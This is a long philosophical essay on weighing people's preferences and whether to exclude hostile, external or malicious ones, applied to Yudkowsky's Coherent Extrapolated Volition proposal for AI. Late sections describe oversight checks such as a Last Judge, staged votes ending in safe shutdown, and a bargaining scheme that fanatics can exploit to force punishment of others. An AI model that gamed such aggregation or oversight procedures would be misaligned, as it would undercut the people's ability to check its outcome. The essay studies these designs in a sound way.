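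Hart and Ng can both be right, because they are adding up different things. If the points measure strength of preference, each neighbour's preference is counted once. If they measure welfare, the swimmers' enjoyment is already counted as 30 points. A neighbour who cares but feels no happier has no welfare to add, so giving him 10 points would count the swimmers' enjoyment again. Harsanyi's theorem does not settle which measure to use, so a designer has to choose.

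Dworkin conceded that his phrase was "meant to summarize the argument, not to make it". Hart had already noticed that it does not fit hostile preferences. If the neighbours wanted the swimmers to go without, they would not be supporting anyone's personal preference, so no preference would even seem to be counted twice. As Hart reads him, Dworkin's real objection in such cases is that people are not treated as equals when they lose because others despise their way of life. This charge is more serious, but it does not apply to two friendly neighbours, who feel no such contempt.

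Hart's best example is the 1967 reform of English law on homosexuality. The disinterested support of liberal heterosexuals may well have decided the outcome in favour of freedom, and Hart asks how the losing side could complain of unequal treatment. A rule against external preferences would have excluded that support as well as the opponents' hostility.

A vote does not show which part of a voter's preference is external, so Dworkin would give people rights to the liberties that external preferences would probably defeat, such as free speech and choice in sexual relations. Hart objects that people would then have fewer rights as prejudice fades, because there would be less for the rights to correct. He also objects that the argument does not help people under a tyranny that appeals to neither votes nor general welfare. An AI that could read people's motives, as Yudkowsky imagines one reading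 Fred's, could separate the external part of a preference from the rest directly, but it would still need a reason to discard the external part.

### What happens to altruism and justice

Dworkin later gave a reason that does not depend on double counting. Suppose that a Nazi wants Aryans to have more of their preferences satisfied, and Jews fewer, because of who they are. Utilitarianism rests on the claim that everyone's preferences have equal weight. Dworkin argues that a utilitarian cannot treat the Nazi's preference neutrally, as one more taste to satisfy, because it contradicts that claim.

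Chang finds two faults in this. First, it would exclude every preference that comes from a rival moral theory, including egalitarian ones like John Rawls's theory of justice. Second, a utilitarian can, without strict contradiction, think a view false, argue against it, and still count the satisfaction of the people who hold it. The legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell treat what they call "tastes for fairness" this way. Chang worries instead that such a utilitarian becomes a pollster, who makes some people worse off by their own standards because a mistaken theory is popular.

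Excluding external preferences would be a bigger loss for CEV than for a village budget, because much of what Yudkowsky wants to extrapolate is people's judgement about how to treat one another. If the programmers removed all external preferences, the AI would have information only about what each person wanted for himself, and the programmers alone would decide how to combine those wants.

In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Michael Winger objected that arguments for a welfare programme, or any form of charity, must depend on external preferences. "Must" is too strong, because a hungry man's own wish for food is a personal preference, and an intense one. But the objection holds for anyone whose own preferences are not counted. In Arbital's version of CEV, animals depend on living people to extend consideration to them. A preference for doing so is external, so a CEV that ignored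 external preferences could not extend that consideration.

But some altruism is hard to defend. Chang describes a white man who wishes black people no harm and even enjoys their success, but enjoys the success of other whites more. He has no political theory, so Dworkin's argument about the Nazi does not apply to him. Chang would still leave the man's partiality out of the sum, because it is incompatible with equal concern for everybody. The same reasoning would exclude a mother's preference for her own children over strangers. Harsanyi at first counted such attachments among a person's own preferences, but later decided to exclude them. One can exclude them from a public sum and still think that mothers should love their children, since the children's own preferences are still counted.

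### Wanting something for oneself because of others

Many preferences about one's own life depend on preferences about other people's lives. An ascetic wants to consume less so that others can have more. Dworkin would discount this preference too, since it is "parasitic upon external preferences". Hart notes that Dworkin treats a white man's wish for segregated company the same way if it comes from prejudice against black people.

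Chang thinks the rule about the ascetic goes too far. If the ascetic's reason doesn't count, a planner should treat his frugality as a distortion and try to get him to consume more. By the same rule, the planner should discourage environmentalists from recycling, because the satisfaction they take in it comes from their convictions. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of an opera singer who would not perform for the fee alone but sings because she likes pleasing an audience. They argue that under Dworkin's theory she should not be allowed to perform. The economist Michael Hanemann similarly pointed out that before the Second Vatican Council, no economist estimating the demand for fish proposed leaving out Catholics on the grounds that they ate it from duty.

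Chang instead asks whose life a moral view governs. People who dislike pornography on moral grounds may want to avoid seeing it themselves, and Chang would count that as a reason to restrict public display. He would give no weight to their wish that a stranger not look at it in private. Under this rule, the ascetic's preference for frugality counts whatever his reasons are, because it concerns his own life.

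The choice between these rules matters for Henry, who wants to die because he feels he is a burden. His wish is about his own life, but he would not have it without his concern for his daughter. Dworkin's treatment of the ascetic would exclude this wish, along with the preference of a patient who turns down an expensive drug so that the money can go to someone else. Chang's rule would count both. The doubt about Henry was whether the wish is really his, and his concern for his daughter does not by itself show that it isn't.

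### Two readers and one book

Even a strict ban on external preferences would not protect Margaret. In the weighted sum, her four children outvoted her by 0.4 to 0.2 in favour of the operation. Suppose that each child's margin of 0.1 consists of 0.04 for Margaret's sake and 0.06 because the child would miss her. The second part is a personal preference, because it concerns the child's own enjoyment of her company. If the AI removes only the first part, the children still outvote her by 0.24 to 0.2, and she still has surgery.

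Distress raises the same problem. If Ng's minding effect works for misery as well as pleasure, people who are miserable at the thought of what their neighbours do in private have a welfare interest in stopping it. Dworkin, in *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981), quotes a British government committee on obscenity that refused to let such distress justify coercion, on the grounds that doing so would deny people any real individual liberty.

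Margaret needs a personal sphere, a set of choices over which one person's preference is decisive. Amartya Sen begins *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) with trivial cases. If you prefer pink walls to white ones, society should let you have them even if most people would like your walls to be white. Whether you sleep on your back or your belly should also be up to you. Sen then shows that even a very small personal sphere can conflict with the Pareto principle, according to which one option is better than another if everybody prefers it.

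His example has two people and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it, because he thinks it would harm Lewd more. Lewd would enjoy reading the book, but he would get more enjoyment from Prude reading it. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) quotes a summary by G. A. Cohen, in which Lewd wants to corrupt Prude more than he wants to be corrupted himself.

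| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

If the choice is between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it, Prude should decide, because only his reading is at stake. He prefers that nobody read it, so that is better. If the choice is between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, Lewd should decide, and he prefers to read it, so that is better. But both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so by the Pareto principle Prude reading it is better than Lewd reading it. As Econlib explains, society then prefers nobody's reading to Prude's, Prude's to Lewd's, and Lewd's to nobody's, so whichever option it picks, it prefers another. Sen's theorem shows that no rule can always avoid such cycles if it accepts every possible set of individual rankings, obeys the Pareto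 principle, and lets at least two people each decide at least one choice.

A weighted sum avoids the cycle by ignoring each man's personal sphere. Say both men give a score of 0 to nobody reading the book. Prude gives −4 to reading it himself and −10 to Lewd reading it, while Lewd gives 6 to reading it himself and 10 to Prude reading it. The totals are 6 for Prude reading it, 0 for nobody and −4 for Lewd, so the sum gives the book to Prude, who doesn't want to read it. If the AI leaves out each man's preferences about what the other reads, the totals become −4 for Prude, 0 for nobody and 6 for Lewd, so Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't have to. This also removes the cycle, because neither man's remaining preferences favor Prude reading the book.

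CEV is open to the same problem. An AI that acts where people's wishes agree would count these two men as agreeing, although one wants to protect the other, who wants to corrupt him. Extrapolation might change their minds, but the example doesn't depend on either man being mistaken about the facts.

Sen concluded that the Pareto principle is unacceptable as a universal rule, though he granted that the idea behind it is very central. Chang keeps the principle and lets people waive their rights. If both men would rather have Prude read the book, they can agree on it, and neither has any reason to invoke his right. This is a good answer for two adults who actually make the bargain. But Prude still dislikes the book, and once Lewd has promised not to read it, Prude is better off not reading it either, so someone would have to make sure that he does. The person who holds a right also has to waive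 it himself. If an AI infers from the two rankings that both men would agree, and then makes Prude read the book, it has taken that decision away from him.

In the same way, Margaret's children can beg her to have the operation. If she agrees for their sake, their preferences have influenced her, but the decision is still hers.

### Who decides and who counts

T. M. Scanlon, in another essay that Nino reprints, describes two purposes that a right can serve. Some rights coordinate people who share a goal, and these lose their force whenever breaking them would serve the goal better. Other rights distribute a valued kind of discretion among people who want to use it differently. For this second kind, it matters who makes the choice as well as whether the choice is good. Scanlon does not think these rights are absolute. For example, a rule limiting each person to one bucket during a water shortage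 has no point when the pump-house is on fire.

The distinction between self-regarding and external preferences helps allocate this kind of discretion. It gives Lewd control over what Lewd reads and Margaret control over what a surgeon does to her heart, without requiring either to show that they will choose well. When lives are at stake, Scanlon expects the value of choosing for oneself to weigh relatively less, and he relies more on mistrust. A person might reasonably join a voluntary scheme that guaranteed him a transplant if he needed one but required him to give up his life for other members if he was picked. Before joining, he could see who would decide and inspect the safeguards. He could not do that with a compulsory scheme, and an AI that acted for everyone would be closer to a compulsory scheme.

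The line between preferences about oneself and preferences about others does not determine whose welfare matters. Overvold leaves the father's wish for his sons out of the father's own good, but the sons' education matters just as much because it still affects the sons. This assumes that the sons count. Similarly, a farmer's treatment of his pigs falls within his personal sphere only if the pigs do not count. If they do, it is no more private than Paul's treatment of his rival. Prude's objection to Lewd's reading and a passer-by's objection to the farmer's cruelty are both external preferences, and an AI that knew only this about them could not tell which objection was made on behalf of a victim.

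## Preferences that another person should not survive

Other people besides Paul might prefer that somebody else die. A nephew may want his aunt to die so that he can inherit her house, a bereaved father may want his son's murderer executed, and a patient may want the only available heart, which the man in the next bed also needs to survive. Like Paul, each of them ranks an outcome in which a certain person dies above one in which that person lives. A weighted sum uses only the rankings and their strengths, so it treats these four people alike.

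### Four reasons for preferring a death

A preference is hostile if the person who holds it wants another person's harm or death for its own sake. Paul's preference is hostile, and so is a sadist's, although a sadist usually wants his victim to suffer and may be disappointed if the victim dies.

The nephew wants his aunt's death as a means of getting her house. He would be satisfied if she gave it to him and moved out. Likewise, an official who wants a hijacker executed to deter other hijackers would be just as satisfied with a prison sentence that deterred them equally well.

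The father wants the murderer dead because he thinks the man deserves it. Of the other cases, this is the closest to hatred, since he may want the execution even if it benefits nobody. But his wish depends on believing the man is guilty. If new evidence cleared the man, the father would want him released, whereas Paul wants his rival dead whatever the rival has done.

The patient accepts the death of the man in the next bed as a side effect of getting the heart, and would be delighted if a second heart arrived. Similarly, a woman who shoots an attacker wants the attack to stop and would be glad if he ran away. But if the patient hopes that a healthy motorcyclist will crash and become a donor, that death is a means rather than a side effect, because the patient needs it to get a heart.

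We can sort most cases by imagining that each person gets everything else he wants while the other person survives. The nephew, the official, the patient and the woman would then no longer want the death. The father would still want it unless he stopped believing the murderer was guilty, and Paul would want it regardless. Real motives are often mixed, though, and the nephew may also hate his aunt.

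Filtering out malicious preferences still leaves much of the danger, because people can prefer someone's death without malice. Suppose five patients each need a different organ, and all would live if a surgeon killed one healthy visitor. The patients need not dislike the visitor, so the filter would not remove their preferences. If each life has the same weight, those preferences outweigh the visitor's by five to one.

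### Hare's case for counting everything

The utilitarian philosopher R. M. Hare would count even hostile preferences at full strength. He started from the principle, quoted by Chang, that morality gives equal weight to the equal interests of everybody. Hare took this to mean that a desire counts according to its strength, whatever its object. He accepted that a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews ought to be satisfied if it were intense enough to outweigh all the suffering involved. Philosophers often call this hypothetical Nazi "Hare's fanatic."

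Hare replied that no actual Nazi had desires that strong, and that critics invent fantastic cases to make utilitarians look like monsters. He thought such cases shock people because they conflict with ordinary moral principles, which are for practical use, often under stress, and have to be simple enough to teach. These principles may therefore give the wrong answer in a case nobody will ever meet, where the right answer would come from unhurried thought with full knowledge of the facts. J. J. C. Smart, another utilitarian, similarly held that a sadist's pleasure is not bad in itself, and that people recoil from it because sadists in our world invariably do harm.

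In 1988 Harsanyi pointed out that this problem can arise even when the persecutors' preferences are not fanatically strong. However strongly each side feels, there is some ratio of Nazis to Jews at which killing all the Jews gives the highest total preference satisfaction. Hare answered that in all actual cases it is better to push institutions to discourage harmful pleasures and hope that people change. As Chang objects, this makes the wrongness of genocide depend on whether the persecutors can change, which is no more plausible than making it depend on how many of them there are.

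Hare's explanation of our intuitions is also incomplete. It explains why they might be mistaken in unusual cases, but gives no reason to think they are mistaken in this one. Someone who has thought about it at leisure may still refuse to give the Nazi's desire any weight. Prejudice can also do damage without outweighing a life. Chang mentions segregation, immigration and laws about homosexuality as areas where counting intolerant preferences could tip a close decision. A scheme that aggregated everyone's preferences on every question would face many close decisions.

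### Harsanyi's appeal to goodwill

Harsanyi, whose theorem supports the weighted sum, excludes "antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment, and malice" from social utility in a 1982 essay that Chang quotes. He argues that our moral commitments to other people rest on general goodwill and human sympathy. Goodwill towards Paul gives us a reason to help him get what he wants, but it cannot oblige us to help him hurt somebody else out of malice. Paul remains a member of the moral community, "but not with his whole personality". The designer would ignore his hatred and count his views on everything else.

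Hare could reply that we owe the rival goodwill too, and can show it by weighing the rival's interest in living against Paul's wish. Harsanyi needs the stronger claim that goodwill towards Paul does not extend to his hatred at all. This is plausible if we think of a good friend, who might help Paul find work or get over an illness but would not see the murder as another favour she regretted having to refuse.

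However, the argument depends on motive, so it does not apply to the nephew, who has no ill will toward his aunt. It is also unclear what the argument implies about the father, because resentment is on Harsanyi's list but the father would say that his resentment is just.

Ten years later, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi excluded preferences on a different basis. He thought it might not matter much whether preferences about things remote from a person's own life, such as conditions in the distant future, stayed in that person's own utility function. But he would certainly exclude them from the social utility function, "together with all other external preferences". A designer who follows this rule can discard Paul's wish without judging his motives, but would also discard the father's wish for an execution and a stranger's wish that the murderer be spared.

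The nephew's wish for the house still counts, because it is a preference about his own enjoyment. In the later paper, a separate idea limits what he may do to get it. Harsanyi allows only two standards for judging a person's preferences: what the person himself would prefer if he were informed, and other people's "morally protected interests", which the norms of morality define. The aunt's life is presumably one of these interests, so a rule about what people may do to one another protects her, however much he wants the house.

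Neither of Harsanyi's exclusions implies that the rival's death would be bad for Paul. Harsanyi judges a person's own good only by that person's informed preferences. If Paul would still hate his rival after learning the facts, satisfying that hatred may raise his utility, but society has no reason to promote that part of his utility.

### Goodin's grounds for laundering

In *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, Goodin distinguishes two ways of keeping hostile preferences from causing harm. An input filter refuses to count them. An output filter rules out certain options however much people want them, as legal rights usually do. Goodin thinks philosophers have turned to rights too quickly, and one of his reasons is respect. If a town weighs its citizens' hatred of a man, it insults him by counting that hatred at all, even if he narrowly survives the count.

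Goodin wants to justify the filter, as far as possible, by people's own preferences. Sometimes a person has a preference about his own preferences. Fred, for example, hopes to become someone who hates nobody, so he would want his murderous wish left out. People may also agree to leave out their own hostile wishes on condition that others do the same. Paul, who has no hope of Fred's kind, might accept this if he thought that other people could turn against him. But Goodin admits that a majority may never need anything in return from a "persistent minority". Only moral principles that the majority already holds can explain why it would protect such people.

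Goodin has a more ingenious argument about sadists, adapted from Hegel's account of masters and slaves. Jon Elster compares the master, who wants recognition from a slave he treats as a thing, to a nation that seeks diplomatic recognition from its own colony. Goodin argues that a sadist similarly enjoys kicking a man more than kicking a dog only because society recognises the man's greater dignity. He concludes that the sadist's preference implies a preference that public policy should respect his victims. But the sadist needs society to recognise human dignity only in general, and it could do that while making an exception of one victim. Paul would not need even this, since he wants his rival gone and does not care whether anyone is humiliated.

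Goodin also claims that people launder their own preferences when they decide things together. Anthropologists observing village meetings in Thailand found that villagers often voted differently on public works than they had said they would, because community-oriented values became more important during the discussion. Studies of American elections found that voters respond more to the state of the national economy than to their own finances. Goodin's explanation is that a single vote almost never decides an election, so a voter can't expect to gain anything from it except the satisfaction of having taken the right stand.

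But this evidence is about selfishness, whereas Paul's problem is malice. The explanation could even imply that people vote more maliciously than they act in private, because a voter whose ballot changes nothing loses nothing by indulging his hatred. Goodin allows in a footnote that people may behave more fanatically in politics than in private life. He also concedes that some perverse preferences, such as "principled malevolence", would remain, and that policy-makers would have to remove them. An AI that inferred preferences from people's private behaviour would lose even the restraint that a public meeting provides.

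### One life against five thousand neighbours

Suppose that Leo lives in a town with 5,000 other people, all of whom mildly dislike him. His preference for staying alive has a strength of 1,000 points. Each neighbour's preference for his death has a strength of only 0.3 points, but together these preferences add up to 1,500, so the sum favours his death. The outcome depends on the town's size, since the sum would favour his survival if he had fewer than 3,334 such neighbours.

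Suppose that Leo's house also stands in the way of a road, which the town can build only if he dies. In one version the road is worth 0.12 points to each neighbour, or 600 in total, and in another it is worth 0.22 points each, or 1,100. These preferences are for a quicker drive to work and involve no malice. The table gives the total in favour of Leo's death. He loses only if it exceeds 1,000.

| How the town treats the hostile preferences | Hatred only | Hatred and a minor road | Hatred and a major road |
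|---|---|---|---|
| Counts them in full | 1,500 | 2,100 | 2,600 |
| Counts them at one tenth | 150 | 750 | 1,250 |
| Caps each person's at 1 point | 1,500 | 2,100 | 2,600 |
| Caps their total at 500 points | 500 | 1,100 | 1,600 |
| Excludes them | 0 | 600 | 1,100 |
| Gives Leo a right not to be killed | Not an option | Not an option | Not an option |

If hateful preferences count at one tenth of their full weight, Leo survives in this town as long as there is no road, but he would not survive in a city of 33,334 people who feel the same way. Chang argues that, in the case of genocide, a discount only changes the ratio of persecutors to victims at which the killing begins, so a liberal theory has to exclude hateful preferences entirely.

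The effect of a cap depends on what it limits. A cap of 1 point per person would stop a single fanatic whose hatred was worth 2,000 points, but it does nothing here because nobody's hatred reaches 1 point. With a cap on the total, hatred alone cannot justify Leo's death, however large the town grows. Hatred could still change the outcome in the case of the minor road. The road's 600 points would not justify his death, but adding 500 points of hatred brings the total to 1,100, which would.

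Exclusion saves Leo in that case, but not when the road is worth more to the town than his life is to him. Only the right protects him in all three columns, because it removes the option before anybody adds anything up. Robert Nozick, whom Chang quotes, similarly thought that people's exercise of their rights fixes some features of the world, and that a social ranking can guide choices only among the possibilities that remain.

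A right not to be killed also has gaps, since it doesn't stop the neighbours from expelling Leo, which they may want to do if they can't kill him. Suppose expulsion would make him 400 points worse off and each neighbour 0.1 points better off, for a total gain of 500. The sum then favours expulsion. Goodin notes this weakness in output filters, which still let perverse preferences affect the choice among the remaining options. Excluding the hostile preferences would let Leo stay.

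The same gap appears when someone will die whatever the town does. If Leo and another man both need the one available heart, giving it to the other man does not violate Leo's right not to be killed. A hospital that counted the town's dislike of Leo would let him die because he is unpopular. Leo therefore needs the right to protect him from people who would profit from his death, and he also needs preferences against his survival to be excluded when rights do not settle who lives.

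### When everybody would gain

*The Problem of Unauthorized Welfare* (Vallentyne 1991) gives an example in which ignoring hostile preferences everywhere makes everyone worse off. Welfare is "unauthorized" if it comes from a source, such as malice or meddling, that a moral theory treats as suspect. In the example, Robert must choose between playing disco and opera. He likes both equally, while Maria enjoys disco and gets nothing from the sound of opera.

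| | Robert | Maria | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disco | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Opera, if Robert enjoys Maria's displeasure | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Opera, if Maria also wants Robert to hear opera | 120 | 70 | 190 |

In the second row, Robert's malice is worth 60 points to him and exactly offsets Maria's loss, so a utilitarian who counts everything must regard disco and opera as equally good. If we ignore the malice, opera gives Robert 60 and Maria 0, and disco is better, which seems right. In the third row, Maria has a meddlesome wish about what Robert listens to, and it matters to her more than her own enjoyment. If we ignore both suspect preferences, we still choose disco, although Robert and Maria would both be better off with opera.

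Vallentyne therefore proposes an intermediate rule called No Worsening. We first find the best options with the suspect welfare left out. We then reject any option that leaves somebody worse off, counting everything he actually cares about, than he would be under every one of those best options. We choose among the remaining options by counting all welfare, including the suspect kind. This gives disco when only Robert is malicious and opera when both of them would gain.

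If the town has no use for a road, No Worsening protects Leo, because the best option when the hatred is ignored is to leave him alone, and killing him would make him worse off than that. Hatred could still count when satisfying it leaves its target no worse off. If Paul's rival had two equally attractive job offers, one of them in Lisbon, Vallentyne's rule would favor the Lisbon job because it would please Paul. Harsanyi would give Paul's pleasure no weight even then.

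But the result depends on the rule's first step. If the major road is worth 1,100 points, killing Leo is the best option even when the hatred is ignored. Sparing him would then leave the neighbours worse off than under the best option, so No Worsening would forbid the town from sparing him. Vallentyne identifies a different difficulty. It may seem implausible to reject an option because one person would lose a little when a very large number of people would each gain a lot. He regards his conditions as first approximations.

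The third row of the table is also a problem for anyone who accepts the Pareto principle, because a filter can discard a preference that everybody shares. Kaplow and Shavell argue that any standard that depends on more than people's levels of utility will sometimes make everyone worse off. Sen would sometimes break the Pareto principle, but Chang keeps it and gives it priority over the filter. A principle of fairness then applies only when preferences conflict and somebody is willing to invoke it for his own protection. Neither Robert nor Maria would object to opera, so the filter does not apply.

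Paul gains very little from this concession, because the Pareto principle can recommend his rival's death only if the rival, all things considered, prefers it too. A duel is more awkward. If the rival hates Paul as much as Paul hates him, each may prefer a fight to the death to both of them living. Their preferences are hostile but agree, so Chang's reasoning seems to let them fight as long as they are well informed and thinking clearly. Anyone who would stop the duel has to accept either that people cannot waive the right to life for such a purpose or that the Pareto principle has exceptions.

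### Whether the filter assumes its own conclusion

Every filter on content is open to the objection that it relies on the designer's own morality, which aggregating people's values was meant to avoid. A designer who already knows that malice deserves no weight seems to have a morality already, and could have used it from the start. Yudkowsky refuses to let the programmers favour compassion over hatred because of a similar worry. Chang quotes the philosopher Eric Rakowski, who suggests that a utilitarianism that excludes external preferences "forsakes its motivating idea".

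Chang answers that this depends on the motivating idea. One justification of utilitarianism is that self-interested people would choose it if they did not know their own desires and abilities. In that case Rakowski is right that every desire should count. Another justification is that utilitarianism expresses equal concern and respect for everybody, and then leaving out external preferences is a way of carrying out that idea. A designer cannot work out which justification to adopt from the preferences themselves. But a designer who counts every preference also makes a moral choice, namely that only the strength of a preference matters, so the circularity objection is no reason to prefer the unfiltered sum.

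It is more useful to ask how much a filter assumes beyond what the aggregation already needed. Excluding Paul's wish assumes little more, because anyone who includes his rival as an equal already accepts that the rival's life matters, and Paul wishes only for the rival's death. The father's case requires a much larger assumption, since people seriously disagree about whether a murderer deserves to die and might expect their views on this to count when their values are aggregated. A designer who removes all retributive preferences rules out the death penalty without consulting anyone. But if the designer keeps them, Paul has a motive to describe his hatred as a demand for justice.

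C. Edwin Baker, a legal scholar whom Chang cites, suggests a narrower filter that assumes less than Dworkin's and removes external preferences only when they deny people's inherent equality or worth. The father's wish might pass, since he can hold that anyone who committed the same crime would deserve the same punishment. But other troubling preferences would also pass. Larry Alexander, another legal scholar, points out that someone can believe certain roles are immoral for women, and others for men, without believing that men and women differ in moral worth.

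Harsanyi's later account is also slightly circular. It leaves the protection of interests to moral norms, which Harsanyi defines by the rule-utilitarian moral code, roughly the set of rules that would most increase social utility. If the town's hatred counted towards social utility, the best code might deny Leo that protection. Harsanyi therefore has to exclude the hatred before working out the code, so his reason for excluding it cannot come from the code. He would have to fall back on his earlier argument about goodwill.

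Of the grounds for disregarding such preferences, Goodin's best avoid circular reasoning when they rely only on what people themselves prefer. But they do not apply to a man who hates steadily, approves of his hatred and never expects to need protection from other people's hatred. To disregard that man's wish, a designer has to hold that the rival's life matters whether or not Paul, or a whole town of people like him, would agree.

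## Hostile preferences under extrapolation and bargaining

If a designer chooses not to filter preferences by content, the rest of the procedure has to deal with hateful ones. In CEV, extrapolation may first remove a person's hatred. If the hatred survives, other people's wishes may outweigh it, and a final check may stop the result. Yudkowsky gives an argument for each stage and acknowledges where it could fail.

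### Fred and Steve

Yudkowsky's test case is Fred, who wants to kill Steve. Yudkowsky would refuse to murder Steve whatever Fred wanted, because he does not have to help people in ways that conflict with his ethics. He sets that aside and asks only whether killing Steve would count as helping Fred.

In the simpler version, Fred has a deeply repressed desire to kill Steve but consciously believes that murder is wrong. In the harder version, Fred has decided to kill Steve and claims to be protecting other people, although his real motive is hatred.

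Finding the hatred does not weaken Fred's wish for Steve's death. But Fred also hopes to become someone who hates nobody, and this hope counts against the wish. He pictures this as turning into a celestial being of pure energy, but the AI predicts that the hope will keep growing even after he learns that no such beings exist. It works out what Fred would want if he hated less, and finds that he would be horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky concludes that the killing is not part of Fred's volition. He calls this a medium-distance extrapolation, so the present Fred would need a lot of persuading to accept it.

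The argument depends on Fred's own hope, because almost any desire disappears if you take away the feeling behind it. If the AI reduced Fred's love for his daughter, he might stop wanting to pay for her schooling, but that wouldn't show that he doesn't really want to pay for it. The AI may subtract the hatred and not the love because Fred wants to lose the hatred and keep the love.

Suppose instead that Fred has no such hope. He thinks that some men, including Steve, deserve to be hated. When the AI shows him that his talk of protecting people was a rationalisation, he admits it and says that hatred is reason enough. The AI predicts that he will think the same in thirty years. Fred has not given it permission to remove anything from his volition, so his wish to kill Steve stays. This Fred is in the same position as Paul, who has hated his rival steadily for twenty years.

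Fred might also be undecided about which of these men to become. In Yudkowsky's terms, this adds spread, because one open decision about a person's character can make many of his later wishes unpredictable. Steve is fairly safe then, since the AI should leave options open when it cannot predict what people will decide.

Extrapolation might also change Fred through the clause "had grown up farther together". Yudkowsky wants the clause to include the social forces that make people nicer, and years among kinder people might make Fred less hostile to Steve. But people also learn hatred from one another, so Fred might become more hostile if he grew up among Steve's other enemies. Yudkowsky allows that extrapolated humanity may judge some social influences not worth extrapolating, though the people making that judgement would have been under the same influences.

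### Hatreds that cancel and hatreds that add up

If some hatred survives extrapolation, Yudkowsky expects much of it to cancel out. He writes that in the Middle East, Belfast and South Asia, each side hates the other, so their wishes conflict, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes add up like the photons in a laser.

Whether hostile preferences cancel out depends on who hates whom. Suppose a country has two large groups, each with 45% of the population, and a small group with the remaining 10%. If the large groups hate each other, a plan to harm either of them has 45% in favour and at least 45% against. If both hate the small group, a plan to harm it has 90% in favour, because their hostile preferences add up just as benevolent ones would.

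The small group's best protection is that CEV also considers how strongly people feel. The group's members would object very strongly because their lives are at stake, and this may be enough to block the plan if the majority feels only mild dislike. It is less likely to be enough if the majority benefits greatly from the harm, and it does not directly protect victims whose wishes the AI does not extrapolate.

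### The cruel majority

Yudkowsky imagines that even after extrapolation, only 20% of people care about being good and the other 80% are selfish. The selfish majority would not vote to make themselves miserable, but they might adopt a rule that lets anyone with computing power do anything with it, including creating innocent minds and torturing them. These voters lose nothing under the rule, and its victims have no vote because they don't exist yet. The 80% might also disenfranchise the 20%, or make sure they grow up selfish too.

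He doubted that most people have no wish to be better, but called his reasoning worthless. He wrote that a cruel majority was "a real possibility" under CEV as he construed it.

Christian Rovner, an early reader, told Yudkowsky this was uncomfortable. Yudkowsky replied that the discomfort came from believing that some things are wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. An AI can learn about inalienable rights only from people who believe in them, and most extrapolated people might not. He asked whether, if a minority believed in an inalienable right and Rovner did not, Rovner would want that belief to have power over him. Rovner answered, "Not over me, but over themselves."

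Yudkowsky would not build even that into the initial dynamic, partly because it would be hard to undo. A collective procedure can result in each person having control over their own affairs. But if the AI starts by following each person's wishes separately, nobody can change the rules about how individuals interact, so any mistake in those rules is permanent.

He also asks what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building such an AI and sincerely wanted to avoid ruining the future. He would not want them to write their own moral principles into it, so he does not write in his. This is a good reason for modesty, but it does not rule out building in some rights. He could also advise the programmers to forbid torture, and most people would be relieved if they took that advice.

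### Off switches and second tries

Yudkowsky lets the programmers refuse the result but not steer it. They could appoint a Last Judge, someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who looks at the predicted outcome and returns a 1 to accept it or a 0 to refuse it. Arbital suggests putting a volunteer in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0. The programmers then learn only that the judge refused, so they can't keep adjusting the AI until the outcome suits them. Yudkowsky would allow them at least three tries, but thinks that anyone who needs many more is incompetent.

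The judge may refuse a good future. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000, when interracial marriage would have disgusted even most abolitionists of their time. He expects any future, however good, to horrify us in some way. The judge also has to accept or refuse the outcome as a whole. If the AI would cure every disease and also have Paul's rival killed, she cannot strike out the killing. She has to decide whether to give up the cures to save one man, the kind of trade-off that put Leo at risk from his neighbours.

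Arbital has a more elaborate answer to the cruel majority. In its version, 90% of extrapolated humanity would happily let people own artificial minds as slaves, as long as they were among the owners. Fairness to everyone is the usual reason for the AI's builders to defer to humanity, but here it also gives them a reason not to, because the artificial people deserve fairness too. The proposal has three stages:

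1. The AI extrapolates everyone on Earth. It then extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contributions, and they vote yes or no on the result.
2. If they vote no, the AI extrapolates everyone again. This time it leaves out any part of a person's decision-making that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power. The contributors vote on this result too.
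3. If they vote no again, the AI shuts down safely.

The AI must also remove strategic thinking from the extrapolations. Otherwise the public might tailor its wishes to pass the vote, and the contributors might reject a tolerable first result because they expected to prefer the second.

Arbital describes the second stage as "poetic justice". Someone whose wishes the AI leaves out cannot complain that the builders acted unilaterally, because he would have done the same. This is a fair answer to a would-be slave owner but a weaker one to the Fred who endorses his hatred, since he, like Paul, may treat everyone else decently. The AI could leave out only his attitude to Steve, since the proposal removes parts of a person's decision-making rather than whole people. But that would be close to excluding preferences for their content, which Yudkowsky wanted to avoid.

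### A parliament that negotiates against a lottery

Arbital also suggests that extrapolated people could settle disagreements through an imaginary parliament. Nick Bostrom proposed the idea in 2009 for a person who is unsure which moral theory is true. In his version, delegates represent the theories, bargain with one another and vote. A delegate whose theory puts great weight on one decision can use most of their influence on it. In the version for CEV, the delegates represent people, so a minority that cares strongly about animals can give way on other matters in order to protect animals.

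The delegates have to negotiate as if a lottery would settle the vote. They treat an option with 30% of the votes as having a 30% chance of winning, although the AI does not draw lots. This is meant to protect minorities. If 51% of people agreed about everything and knew that they would win, they would have no reason to offer the other 49% anything, but having to act as though they might lose makes them look for a compromise. Without a compromise, each delegate votes for his own favourite outcome, which amounts to making a randomly chosen person dictator. This is called the random-dictator baseline.

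Thomas Cederborg found that this baseline gives an advantage to people who hate others. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023), a few fanatics regard everyone else as heretics and want the AI to hurt them as much as possible, but would accept a lesser punishment if it were nearly certain. The heretics' delegates must treat the fanatics' few votes as a real chance of the maximum punishment. To avoid that risk, they also vote for the lesser punishment, which gets nearly all the votes even though few people wanted it.

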